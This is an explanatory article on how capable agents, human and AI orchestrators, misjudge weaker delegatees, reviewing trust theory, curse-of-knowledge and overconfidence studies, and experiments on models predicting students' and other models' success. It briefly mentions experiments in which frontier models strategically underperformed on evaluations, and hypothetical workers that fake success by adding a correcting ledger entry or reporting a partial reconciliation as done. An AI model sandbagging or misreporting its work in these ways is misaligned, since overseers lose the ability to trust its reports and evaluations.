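# Delegating tasks beyond a delegatee's ability: how capable agents misjudge weaker ones, and how to estimate competence before assigning work

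## What it means to delegate beyond a delegatee's ability

To delegate is to assign a task to another agent while remaining responsible for the result. Delegation is worthwhile only if the other agent can do the work. A manager may give a new employee an account that takes ten years' experience to handle, and an AI model may pass a difficult debugging job to a cheaper model that will get it wrong. Both mistakes can happen because the delegating agent overestimates the other's ability. People have long made this error, and it became an engineering problem when developers began to build systems in which a strong AI model divides a job among weaker models.

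Suppose a strong model is in charge of moving a company's reporting system to a new database, and it delegates three jobs to a weaker model. The first is to rename a set of fields according to a list. The second is to rewrite a query so that it runs on the new database and returns the same monthly totals as before. The third is to find out why two ledgers that should agree do not, which would take a skilled person about two hours. The weaker model can do the first two jobs but probably not the third. The list gives the new names, and the old totals show whether the new query is right, but the ledger job comes with no steps to follow and no known answer to check against. Whoever does it has to decide where to look, consider several possible causes at once, and notice when an explanation accounts for only part of the difference.

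### The terms

The *delegator* is the agent, human or AI, that assigns a task and is responsible for the result, and the *delegatee* is the agent that receives the task. In an AI system like the one above, they are usually called the *orchestrator* and the *worker*. *Task demand* is the length of a task and the skills, context and tools needed to complete it successfully. *Success probability* is the chance that a given delegatee completes a given task to the required standard.

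To illustrate with invented numbers, the worker's true probability of success is 98% for the renaming, 90% for the query and 25% for the ledgers, while the orchestrator estimates 99%, 95% and 80%. *Overestimation* means that the delegator's estimate is higher than the true figure. The orchestrator overestimates the worker on every job, by one, five and fifty-five percentage points, but only the error on the ledgers does any harm.

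A *capability mismatch* is an assignment that demands more than the delegatee can reliably do. It can occur without overestimation, which is a mistaken belief about the delegatee's ability. For example, an orchestrator may correctly estimate that the worker has a 25% chance of success on the ledgers and still assign them, because an attempt takes few resources and the orchestrator will check the answer. Overestimation can also occur without a mismatch, as with the query, where the 95% estimate is too high but the assignment is still sensible. How much success counts as "reliable" depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it.

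Under these definitions, whether a worker is good enough depends on the task. The same model has a 98% chance of success on one job and a 25% chance on another within the same migration. The difficulty of a task can also change. If the orchestrator adds the import logs and the date the ledgers first diverged, the task becomes easier, and the worker's chance of success may rise considerably.

The other consequence is that capability is a probability, so a single outcome is weak evidence of it. A worker with a 25% chance of success still gets one such job in four right, on average. A correct answer on the ledgers would therefore not show that the orchestrator's 80% estimate was right, nor would one botched renaming show that the worker is unfit for renaming.

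### Calibration and discrimination

Over many tasks, a delegator's estimates can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success will succeed. *Discrimination* is how reliably tasks that succeed get higher probabilities than tasks that fail, even if the probabilities are too high or too low overall.

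Suppose a worker completes six of ten jobs and fails the other four. A "flat" orchestrator that gives every job a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, because six in ten do succeed, but it has no discrimination, because it gives the same estimate to jobs that succeed and jobs that fail. An "inflated" orchestrator that gives 95% to each of the six successes and 75% to each of the four failures discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated. Its estimates average 87% when only 60% of the jobs succeed, and all the jobs it rates at 75% fail.

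Suppose both orchestrators follow the rule "delegate anything above 70%". The flat orchestrator delegates nothing and does six jobs itself that the worker could have done. The inflated one delegates everything, and four jobs fail. If the threshold rises to 85%, the inflated orchestrator delegates exactly the six jobs that the worker can do, but no threshold lets the flat one separate those jobs from the rest. Uniformly overestimating workers is therefore easier to correct, provided that somebody records how the jobs turned out. An orchestrator that cannot tell the ledger job from the query needs better information about the tasks or the worker, because correcting its average estimate will not help it distinguish between them.

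### The authority gradient

Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), gave the problem its current formulation in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which proposes a framework for delegation among AI agents and people. They also review what is known about delegation in human organisations, and borrow the idea of an *authority gradient*, a large disparity in capability, experience and authority between two people that impedes communication and leads to errors. The standard example is a cockpit with a senior captain and a junior co-pilot.

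They say that the term comes from aviation and cite a 1992 paper by Alkov and colleagues on navy and marine helicopter mishaps. It may be older. *Trans-cockpit authority gradient*, a question on a pilots' forum by AnttiK (2023), traces the concept to Elwyn Edwards in 1975 or 1988. AnttiK was preparing academic work on the subject but had found only citations of Edwards's work. A forum post is weak evidence, but it is enough to leave open when the term was coined.

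The idea passed from aviation into medicine, where researchers have attributed a significant percentage of errors to the way senior practitioners supervise, according to Tomašev and colleagues, who give no figure. They describe two ways such an error can happen. The senior person may overestimate what the junior knows and so give an under-specified request, or the gradient may be steep enough that the junior keeps quiet about a doubt.

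Both routes have a counterpart among AI agents, in their view. A worker may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, and a more capable delegator may "presume a missing level of capability" in the delegatee and so hand over a task of the wrong complexity. The quoted phrase means that the delegator credits the delegatee with an ability it lacks. It could also be read to mean that the delegator thinks the ability is missing, but that doesn't fit the human case, in which a senior doctor leaves things unsaid. A doctor who underestimated a junior's knowledge would spell everything out.

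Tomašev and colleagues offer this as an analogy. They write that such situations "may occur" in AI delegation and report no experiment in which an orchestrator misjudged a worker. The analogy is also loose. In a hospital or a cockpit, rank, experience and skill mostly go together, and much of the trouble comes from rank, whereas the only sure difference between two models is capability. Whether a capability gap alone makes the stronger party overestimate the weaker one is an empirical question. The next section covers research on why it might do so in people, but the question still has to be tested in models.

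### Competence, willingness and circumstances

An older theory helps identify which of the delegator's beliefs is wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argued that the notion of a software agent working on someone's behalf rests on delegation, which therefore needs its own theory. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, wrote that agent A delegates when it needs or likes an action of agent B and includes that action in its own plan. They write the task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the world state it produces. Their conditions for A to rely on B include two separate beliefs. The first is that B has the power to achieve τ. The second is that B will achieve it in time and, if B is the kind of agent that has intentions, that B intends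 to.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, turned these beliefs into a product:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly A believes one of three things: that the circumstances allow B to succeed, that B is able to do the task, and that B will actually do it. The third factor is itself the product of A's beliefs that B intends to act and that B will persist. In the ledger example, a worker with every permission, full willingness and an ability of 0.25 scores 0.25. So does a fully able and willing worker with only a one-in-four chance of getting into the second ledger. Although the scores are the same, the first case calls for a different worker or an easier task, and the second calls for a password.

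That difference is the core of their argument against treating trust as only a probability. They also hold that two delegators with the same overall estimate may reasonably decide differently, depending on whether they doubt the agent or the situation. A good estimate of the probability of success is still most of what a delegator needs to decide whether to assign a task, but it is not enough to diagnose a failure.

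One weakness of the formula is that it treats the factors as independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves observe that someone who trusts an agent's abilities also trusts it to create opportunities and deal with obstacles. An able worker would notice that it had no access to the second ledger and ask for it, while a weak one might reconcile the first ledger with itself and report success. Ability and willingness are also hard to tell apart in practice. When a worker stops at the first plausible explanation, an observer can't easily tell whether it was capable of continuing.

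How much competence a delegator needs to assume also depends on how it frames the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish closed delegation, in which the delegator specifies the actions completely, from open delegation, in which it names a result and leaves the plan to the delegatee. They point out that open delegation presupposes that the delegator has a model of the delegatee's "intellectual" competence, which is its ability to find a plan, choose among alternatives, persist with one and check its own performance. The renaming is nearly closed but the ledger job is open, so the orchestrator needs to know more about the worker before assigning the ledger job, which is also the more demanding of the two for the worker.

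### Failures that look like overestimation

A worker can get the ledgers wrong even when the orchestrator has not overestimated its ability. The brief may have been too vague. If the orchestrator wrote "sort out the ledgers" and the worker made the totals match by adding a correcting entry, a stronger worker might have done the same. Or the worker may have lacked read access to one of the ledgers, in which case no worker could have done the job.

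A useful check is to ask whether the orchestrator would have succeeded in the worker's place, with the same brief and permissions. If not, the fault lies in the brief or the circumstances; if so, the worker's competence is in doubt. The check is imperfect for vague briefs, because how vague a brief is depends on the reader. Three lines may be enough for a model that knows how the company books late invoices and useless to one that doesn't. In that case, the brief is short because the orchestrator overestimated the worker, as with the senior doctor.

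A delegatee whose aims differ from the delegator's raises a separate issue, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Such a delegatee may withhold information or effort, so the delegator can judge its competence correctly but still misjudge its willingness to do the work. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite controlled experiments in which frontier models strategically underperformed on evaluations. A delegator that relied on such an evaluation would underestimate the model's ability.

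Underestimating a delegatee also does harm, but it attracts less notice because nothing visibly fails. If the orchestrator keeps the renaming for itself, clerical work gets done at a top model's price. Castelfranchi and Falcone write that a delegator with too little confidence misses good partners, waits for too much proof, checks so often that it interferes, and specifies the task so tightly that the delegatee's competence is wasted. Too much confidence leads to delegating to an incompetent agent, lack of control, and delegation that is more open than the agent can handle. They also distinguish a delegator that misjudges the agent from one that judges it correctly but accepts too much risk. The second already has a good estimate of the agent and needs a stricter rule for deciding when to delegate.

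### Delegation by a model's own judgement

By mid-2026, users were leaving these estimates to the models. In July, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, described how he had prompted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while running Fable, a top model whose price was about to rise. He told it to "use your judgement to decide an appropriate lower power model" for all coding tasks and run that model in a subagent, as a worker. Another developer, Jesse Vincent, had suggested this. It fitted advice Willison had just heard from the Claude Code team, who recommended letting the strongest models use their own judgement rather than giving them rules.

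Claude turned the instruction into a standing note for later sessions. Under it, Sonnet, a mid-range model, does substantive implementation, and Haiku, a smaller one, does trivial or mechanical edits. Design, auditing, data synthesis and "anything judgment-heavy" stay with the main model, which also reviews the workers' results before committing them. Willison thought this seemed to be working well, as he was getting a great deal done and his Fable allowance was shrinking more slowly. This is one user's early impression, and he gave no count of the tasks that came back wrong.

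The note is sensible, but it sorts tasks by kind and doesn't estimate the probability of success. An orchestrator following it in the migration would correctly assign the renaming to Haiku and the query to Sonnet. Who gets the ledgers depends on how the orchestrator describes the job. It would keep an audit for itself, but if it described the same work as fixing the code behind a report with incorrect totals, it would treat the job as implementation and give it to a worker that would probably fail.

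## Why capable people overestimate less capable ones

A capability gap doesn't have to cause overestimation, since a strong delegator could know exactly how weak its delegatee is. Experiments with people point to three errors in these estimates. Capable people find it hard to set aside what they know when they predict what someone without that knowledge will do. They tend to assume that others can do what they can. And after seeing one good answer, they expect more good answers on tasks that only look similar. These errors affect different tasks, and not all of them grow with the gap in ability.

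### The curse of knowledge

*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested an assumption economists had generally made, that people can set aside their extra knowledge when predicting the judgement of someone who knows less. In the study, 51 business students read January 1980 reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for that year. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added, and guessed the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the actual earnings, which the first group had never seen, but their guesses leaned towards those figures.

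One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less the next year. Camerer and colleagues point out that this remark stands out only because it explains the outcome. A reader who knows the outcome sees the remark as an obvious clue that the first group must have used.

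They describe the bias with a weight, *w*:

guess about the other person = *w* × informed prediction + (1 − *w*) × uninformed prediction

At *w* = 0 there is no bias, and at *w* = 1 the informed person thinks everyone else knows what they know. The error is therefore *w* times the gap between the two predictions.

The formula was made for earnings forecasts, but it can be adapted to delegation by replacing the informed prediction with the delegator's own chance of success and the uninformed one with the delegatee's true chance. Suppose a senior analyst would never fail at any of the three migration jobs, and a junior colleague has the worker's chances of 98%, 90% and 25%. If *w* is one half, the analyst's estimates of the colleague's chances are 99%, 95% and 62.5%. The bias is equally strong each time, but the error is one percentage point on the renaming and 37.5 on the ledgers, because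 the two people's chances differ most on the ledgers. On this account, delegators will assign tasks that are too hard wherever success depends on something they know and the delegatee doesn't, and a wider gap will make the error larger. The prediction about wider gaps assumes that *w* stays the same as the gap grows, which the experiment did not establish.

The same bias affects how people brief others. For her 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked some participants to tap the rhythm of a song and others to recognise it. The tappers greatly overestimated how recognisable their songs were, according to *Tappers and Listeners*, an entry on a personal website. A tapper hears the melody in their head while the listener hears only knocks. Likewise, an analyst who writes "reconcile the ledgers" may think the instruction is complete because they have the whole procedure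 in mind.

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Hinds (1999) studied how well experts predict novices' performance, a judgement much closer to delegation. According to a summary by Think Insights, a consultancy site, the experts were consistently overconfident and underestimated how many errors novices would make and how long they would need. This second-hand account matches what the curse of knowledge would predict. The site also argues that seniority makes the problem worse. It says partners who spend years among other partners lose touch with what beginners find hard, and they mistake juniors' silence for understanding when the juniors are afraid of looking unprepared. This is another example of the authority gradient, but it is a consultant's observation, not an experimental finding.

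Several remedies failed. Camerer and colleagues paid MBA students a dollar for every guess within 10% of the right answer, and told some of them the right answer after each guess. The 13 who got this feedback were no less biased than the 19 who got only the money. Students who had not seen the actual earnings guessed the first group's predictions without systematic error, so the extra knowledge was the source of the bias. Explicit warnings didn't help either in a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell. Camerer also auctioned the information from the earnings study in preliminary experiments he reported in 1992, and the results suggest that some people choose to acquire it even though it biases them.

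Trading reduced the bias. Two groups of nine students who knew the actual earnings bought and sold assets that paid out an earlier group's average prediction, so anyone who misjudged that prediction could lose money. Their judgements after trading showed about half the bias of people who judged alone, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids and trades, and traders had a fair idea of how they ranked. A manager assigning a job has no such market. Asking several colleagues for an estimate might also reduce the bias somewhat, but only if those who judge well know it and speak up.

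Hindsight bias may also keep delegators from noticing the curse of knowledge through experience. People who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Camerer and colleagues argue that this makes people remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, which removes the feedback that would have corrected them. When the ledger job fails, the analyst may recall having had doubts all along, and may also blame the junior for missing a cause that looks obvious only in hindsight.

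The curse of knowledge could worsen an expert's calibration, which is fairly easy to correct, or their discrimination, which is harder to correct. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023) reports four experiments on both. In each of several rounds, participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers.

### One's own ability as the norm

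*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is best known for finding that the weakest performers greatly overestimate themselves, but its results for the strongest performers matter more for delegation. Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test, then asked them how many questions they had got right and how they ranked among their classmates. The top quarter, 19 students, scored at the 89th percentile on average but placed their performance at the 70th. They estimated their own scores accurately, averaging 16.9 correct answers against an actual 16.4, so their mistake was to overestimate how well their classmates had done.

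Kruger and Dunning attribute this to the *false-consensus effect*, the tendency to assume that others think and answer as we do. The top students found the right answers, so they assumed their classmates had found most of them too. An earlier test of logical reasoning fits this explanation less well, because the top quarter also underestimated their own scores, guessing 14.0 when they had 16.9. At least part of their error was therefore about themselves.

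Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters back and gave each student five classmates' tests to grade, which reflected the range of scores in the class. Afterward, the top students raised their estimate of their own rank from about the 70th percentile to about the 80th, closing roughly half the gap to their actual rank. Their estimates of their own scores hardly changed, as one would expect if they had learned something about other people. The bottom quarter graded the same range of tests but did not lower their estimates.

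This remedy removed only half the error, but feedback on the earnings forecasts had failed, perhaps because it gave people just one average about one company before they moved on to a different company. The graders read five people's complete answers to a test they had taken themselves. A delegator could do something equivalent by reading a few pieces of the delegatee's work on the kind of task to be assigned.

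Later work has reduced the estimated size of the original effect. The highest scorers on any single test include some who were lucky and had no reason to expect so high a rank. Similarly, some of the lowest scorers were unlucky and had reason to expect a better one. Krueger and Mueller in 2002 and Feld and colleagues in 2017 showed that this statistical artefact, called regression to the mean, could account for much of the unskilled-and-unaware effect, though not all of it. It must also account for some of the top students' apparent modesty, but it doesn't easily explain why they changed their minds after grading.

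Burson, Larrick and Klayman objected in 2006 that the pattern depends on how hard the task is. If everyone taking an easy test guesses that they rank at about the 70th percentile, the best students will be nearly right and the worst will greatly overestimate themselves. On a hard test where everyone guesses the 35th percentile, the worst will be nearly right and the best will greatly underestimate themselves. Both results can occur even if skilled people have no better insight into their own performance than unskilled people.

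The objection makes the problem worse for a delegator. In *When Thinking You're Better than Average Predicts Overconfidence*, Larrick, Burson and Soll review research showing that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance but think they are worse than average. On easy tasks they underestimate it but think they are better than average. As an invented example, suppose the average score on a hard test is 8 out of 20. People might think they scored 10 and others 11, overrating others by three points. If the average on an easy test is 17, they might think they scored 16 and others 15, underrating others by two.

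A delegator with these beliefs would keep the renaming, even though the junior could do it, and hand over the ledgers, which are beyond the junior's ability. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, similarly says that teams may also underestimate how hard difficult work is for other people.

This pattern could arise even if nobody took their own ability as the norm. Someone who has little idea how others perform will guess near the middle, which is too high for a hard task and too low for an easy one. The error would then depend on the task's difficulty and not on the delegator's ability. If delegators instead start from their own ability and adjust too little, a stronger delegator will overestimate the same junior by more than a weaker one would. Kruger and Dunning's experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it compared the top quarter of students with the bottom quarter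 and did not vary the gap between a judge and the person judged.

### Generalising from one success

A delegator often has some evidence about the delegatee, such as a task it has already done well, and must infer from it what else the delegatee can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference about language models.

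Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person a model's answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard language-model benchmarks, which cover subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that were likely to.

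People generalised in consistent ways. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small and by then old language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether an answer to one would change people's beliefs about the other. Given one pair where beliefs changed and one where they did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In some of its predictions, a right answer to an easy question did little to change people's beliefs about a hard one, while a wrong answer to an easy question greatly lowered their confidence in the model that gave it.

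These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail for a language model. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a plain arithmetic expression wrong. It followed a series of position changes in a football team but failed on an almost identical problem. It could say what Hume thought morality was based on but not which of two acts was clearly wrong. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

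Because of such errors, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic, and the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If the questions are evenly divided, it gets a third of them wrong.

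To see whether this happened with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared how eight of them performed with what people would expect after seeing one answer. A model scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. When both kinds of question counted equally, which suits a user who delegates anything above a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, came last with 0.466. When the score was weighted for a user who demands a 99% chance of success, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379.

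The reversal is a difference of 0.013 across 500 sampled pairs of questions. BERT predicted the beliefs used in the comparison, since nobody surveyed people about all those pairs. The absolute scores are more striking. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model can answer the questions it gets wrong. A score just under 0.4 therefore means that people would give the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, whichever model they were judging. A user who demanded 99% wouldn't assign most of those questions to the model, so the score measures misplaced confidence rather than the number of bad assignments.

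The models in the study are long out of date, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. The way people generalise may persist, although Vafa and colleagues expect that to change too as people get to know the models better. The researchers tested only what people infer from a single answer, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds. They suggest interfaces that show where a model performs well, but did not test one.

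This kind of error leads delegators to assign tasks that only seem similar to, or easier than, something the delegatee has done. A delegator might give a worker a second query because it rewrote the first correctly, even though only the second involves currency conversion. The size of the error depends on how the delegatee's strengths are distributed and doesn't necessarily depend on the gap in ability. It may even grow as the delegatee improves, because the delegator has more successes to generalise from. By contrast, the error caused by the curse of knowledge shrinks as the delegatee catches up with the delegator.

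### From predictions to assignments

Almost all the people in these experiments made predictions, without assigning work to anyone or having to deal with the result. The traders in the earnings study came closest, since a wrong price could lose them money, but the sums were small and nobody's work depended on their judgement. A manager can ask to see earlier work or check progress halfway through, which might reduce the error. A manager who badly wants to be rid of a job might make a larger error. None of these experiments measured either influence.

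The gaps between people in these studies were also unlike those in most delegation. In the earnings study, the two groups differed only in whether they knew a single number, which an informed person could have passed on in a sentence. An analyst can tell a junior when the ledgers diverged, but can't pass on ten years' practice in finding the cause. Kruger and Dunning's strongest and weakest students did differ in skill, but they had all got into the same university. Neither study shows how far a specialist will misjudge a beginner, let alone how far one language model will misjudge another.

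Even an exact measure of the bias wouldn't show how often people assign work that is too hard, because that also depends on how likely success must be before they delegate. The analyst who gives the junior a 62.5% chance of succeeding with the ledgers would hand over the job if the threshold were 60%, but keep it if the threshold were 80%.

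## Whether AI delegators misjudge weaker agents

An AI delegator might overestimate its workers on average, or it might fail to tell the jobs they can do from the jobs they can't. A further claim is that greater ability causes the error, in which case a stronger delegator would judge the same worker less accurately. A study can support one of these claims and leave the others open.

Most of the evidence comes from education, where researchers want to know how hard a question is before any student tries it. Fewer studies examine how well models predict other models' answers, or which models an orchestrator chooses to call.

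### Predicting how students will do

The clearest case of overestimation comes from a chemistry tutoring program. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used records of ten US university students who spoke their thoughts aloud while working out the quantities in chemical reactions. For each of 630 steps, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read what the student had just said and estimated the probability that the student would get the step right. Its estimates averaged 69%, but the students got only about 36% of the steps right. When GPT-4.1 also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, its average estimate rose to 83%, which increased the overestimate from 33 percentage points to 47.

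Borchers and colleagues compare this to experts' blind spot about novices. In another part of the study, they asked GPT-4.1 to continue a student's thoughts as a novice would, and it often wrote a nearly complete expert solution. In one case, the student had said only "Two atoms". The extra context made the model's estimates worse, possibly because a model given the whole problem can solve it, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

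The estimates also distinguished poorly between steps that succeeded and steps that failed. A common measure of this discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.528 with little context and 0.572 with more, so the context that worsened its calibration slightly improved its discrimination.

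The size of the overestimate depended heavily on the form of the question. When GPT-4.1 had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success on 42% of the steps with little context and 56% with more, while the actual success rate was 36%. Neither version of the question included the students' usual success rate. Answering "36%" every time would have removed the average error, but, like the flat orchestrator in the first section, it would not have separated likely successes from likely failures.

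*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions for a broader test of whether models can tell hard from easy. The researchers collected more than 4,000 questions with recorded difficulty for real test-takers, from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They showed 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard it was. They then compared each model's ranking of the questions with the ranking by difficulty for test-takers, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44.

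The more advanced models also placed most questions towards the easy end of the scale. Li and colleagues conclude that these models overestimate students. That is plausible, but a model may also rate everything as easy because it uses the scale differently from the examiners. The chemistry study is better evidence of overestimation because GPT-4.1 gave probabilities of success rather than difficulty scores, and those probabilities could turn out to be wrong.

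Newer models may be better at ranking questions by difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked Claude Opus 5, a top Anthropic model released in July 2026, to rate medical exam questions. Its ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.443 on the US licensing exam and 0.488 on an exam for physician assistants. GPT-5, the best model in the earlier study, reached 0.36 on licensing questions from the same collection, though the two studies may have used different questions from it.

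Xiong and colleagues also found that smaller models judged difficulty better when they compared two questions than when they rated each one separately. Combining these comparisons with other signals brought freely downloadable models up to the level of Claude Opus 5. An orchestrator might likewise find it easier to say whether the worker is more likely to fail at the query or the ledgers than to estimate the chance of failure for each. But a ranking alone wouldn't show which tasks it can safely delegate.

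How well a model does also depends on the material. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.55 on SAT mathematics. But when Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (*Take Out Your Calculators*, 2026) asked it what percentage of US schoolchildren would get a mathematics question right, its answers correlated only weakly with the real percentages (0.01 to 0.15).

### Pretending to be weaker

A model can try to imitate a weaker agent and see where the imitation fails, instead of estimating the agent's chances directly. Li and colleagues asked their 21 models to answer the exam questions as a student with a poor grasp of the subject. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 fell from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical exam and from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, and it did slightly better on the verbal part.

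Li and colleagues call this a curse of knowledge, arguing that the models are too capable to fail on request. But weak models' scores didn't change much either. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, went from 23.0% to 22.4% on SAT mathematics, where it had little knowledge to suppress. The models may instead have done little with a vague instruction, since the researchers deliberately kept the description of the weak student short to see how the models would interpret it.

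Fuller descriptions seem to help. Acquaye and colleagues used 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government programme that publishes what share of a nationally representative sample of pupils got each question right. They gave ten open models concrete descriptions of what pupils at four levels can do, and had each model simulate a class of 300. The simulated pupils at higher levels did better. For the main models, the share of a simulated class that got a question right correlated with the real share at between 0.40 and 0.78.

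Models in Google's Gemma family produced the most realistic classes, though they were not the best at maths. Some got fewer than three-quarters of the questions right when answering for themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B got 93% right, but its correlations were only 0.51 to 0.62. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model can reproduce the pattern of pupils' failures only if the questions are hard for it too.

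The model family could also explain this result. Llama-3-8b and Gemma-3-27b answered 81% and 83% of these questions correctly, but the Llama model's correlations were 0.42 to 0.44 and the Gemma model's were above 0.70. Qwen3-4b, which was as accurate as the larger Qwen model, also simulated pupils better than the weaker Llama model did. How a company trains its models evidently matters, and ten models from three companies are too few to separate that effect from the effect of mathematical ability.

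Even the good simulations captured only how often pupils failed. The simulated class's most popular wrong answer matched the real pupils' on 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% expected by chance. An orchestrator could therefore use such a simulation to estimate how likely a worker is to fail, but not to warn the worker about a particular mistake.

Failing to set knowledge aside can also affect what a model tells someone else. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, studied models that speak as characters in games. In one scene, the model plays a character who doesn't know Spanish and overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. When a companion asks what they were discussing, the model reveals both the object and its location.

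Zhang wrote 480 scenes of this kind, each with a twin in which the hidden object and place were different. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the replies that named the twin's fact. Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, characters revealed speech in a language they didn't know at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing. For speech they couldn't hear, the rate was 72 points above guessing. Yet when asked out of character whether the character had understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models were right in at least 87% of scenes, so they could usually identify what the character didn't know but often didn't apply it when playing the role.

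An orchestrator could make the same mistake in a brief. It might correctly report that the worker has not seen the import logs, then write instructions that make sense only to someone who has. Zhang did not test briefs, and five of the six leading commercial models in the study never leaked the character's secrets at more than 9 points in the main tests. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, but at 3 when the model had more room to reason.

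A model that leaks nothing in one format may leak in another. Gemma-4-31B leaked nothing in one set of prompts, but its rate rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's data. Showing a model only what its character could observe stopped the leak altogether. The equivalent for delegation would be to give a fresh copy of the orchestrator the brief without the job's history and have it identify what is missing.

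### Predicting another model's answers

Students are poor stand-ins for AI workers, and experiments with pairs of models give more favourable results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model is the best judge of its own answers. Using roughly 10,000 past answers marked right or wrong, they trained models to predict whether further answers would be right. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects.

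One comparison used Qwen2.5-72B, which answers about 83.5% of the questions correctly, and the somewhat weaker Llama3-70B, which answers about 78.3% correctly. When both could see Llama's answers, Qwen was more accurate than Llama itself at judging whether those answers were right (84.4% versus 80.7%).

Almost all of Qwen's advantage disappeared when Llama's answers were hidden. Qwen's predictions of Llama's success were correct on 78.2% of questions, and Llama's own predictions were correct on 77.6%. A predictor that can see an answer can compare it with its own, and a stronger model's own answer is more often right. Without the answer, it has to predict from the kind of question whether the other model will get it wrong, and being good at answering the questions helps much less with that.

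Delegators face both situations. Before assigning the ledger job, an orchestrator has only the task and information about the worker, but afterward it can inspect the result. Qwen's advantage suggests that a strong orchestrator should be good at checking a weaker worker's answers, at least when they are short and the orchestrator is competent in the subject. That advantage doesn't show that the orchestrator would choose the right jobs to delegate.

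With the answers hidden, both models still learned to give higher probabilities to the questions Llama would get right, with an AUC of about 0.75. Their probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average error of about three percentage points. Their accuracy doesn't show this, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so predicting "right" every time would be about as accurate. GPT-4.1 had done far worse on both AUC and calibration with the chemistry students, but it had no record of past results to learn from.

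For judging an agent, a record of its past answers can matter more than the judge's own capability. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the past answers of eight models, including Llama3-70B. Qwen could then tell Llama's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.849, whereas Llama's own confidence, without such training, had an AUC of 0.584. The comparison favors Qwen because only Qwen was trained for the task, but it shows that a judge needn't be more capable than the agent it judges.

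The small model's skill transferred only partly to a new kind of task. When Xiao and colleagues gave it trivia questions instead of MMLU questions, it still separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUC 0.896), but its average calibration error was 10.5 points. Correcting the probabilities with a sample of 5% of the trivia data cut the error to about three points. The model could see the answers when it made these estimates.

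### Which workers orchestrators choose

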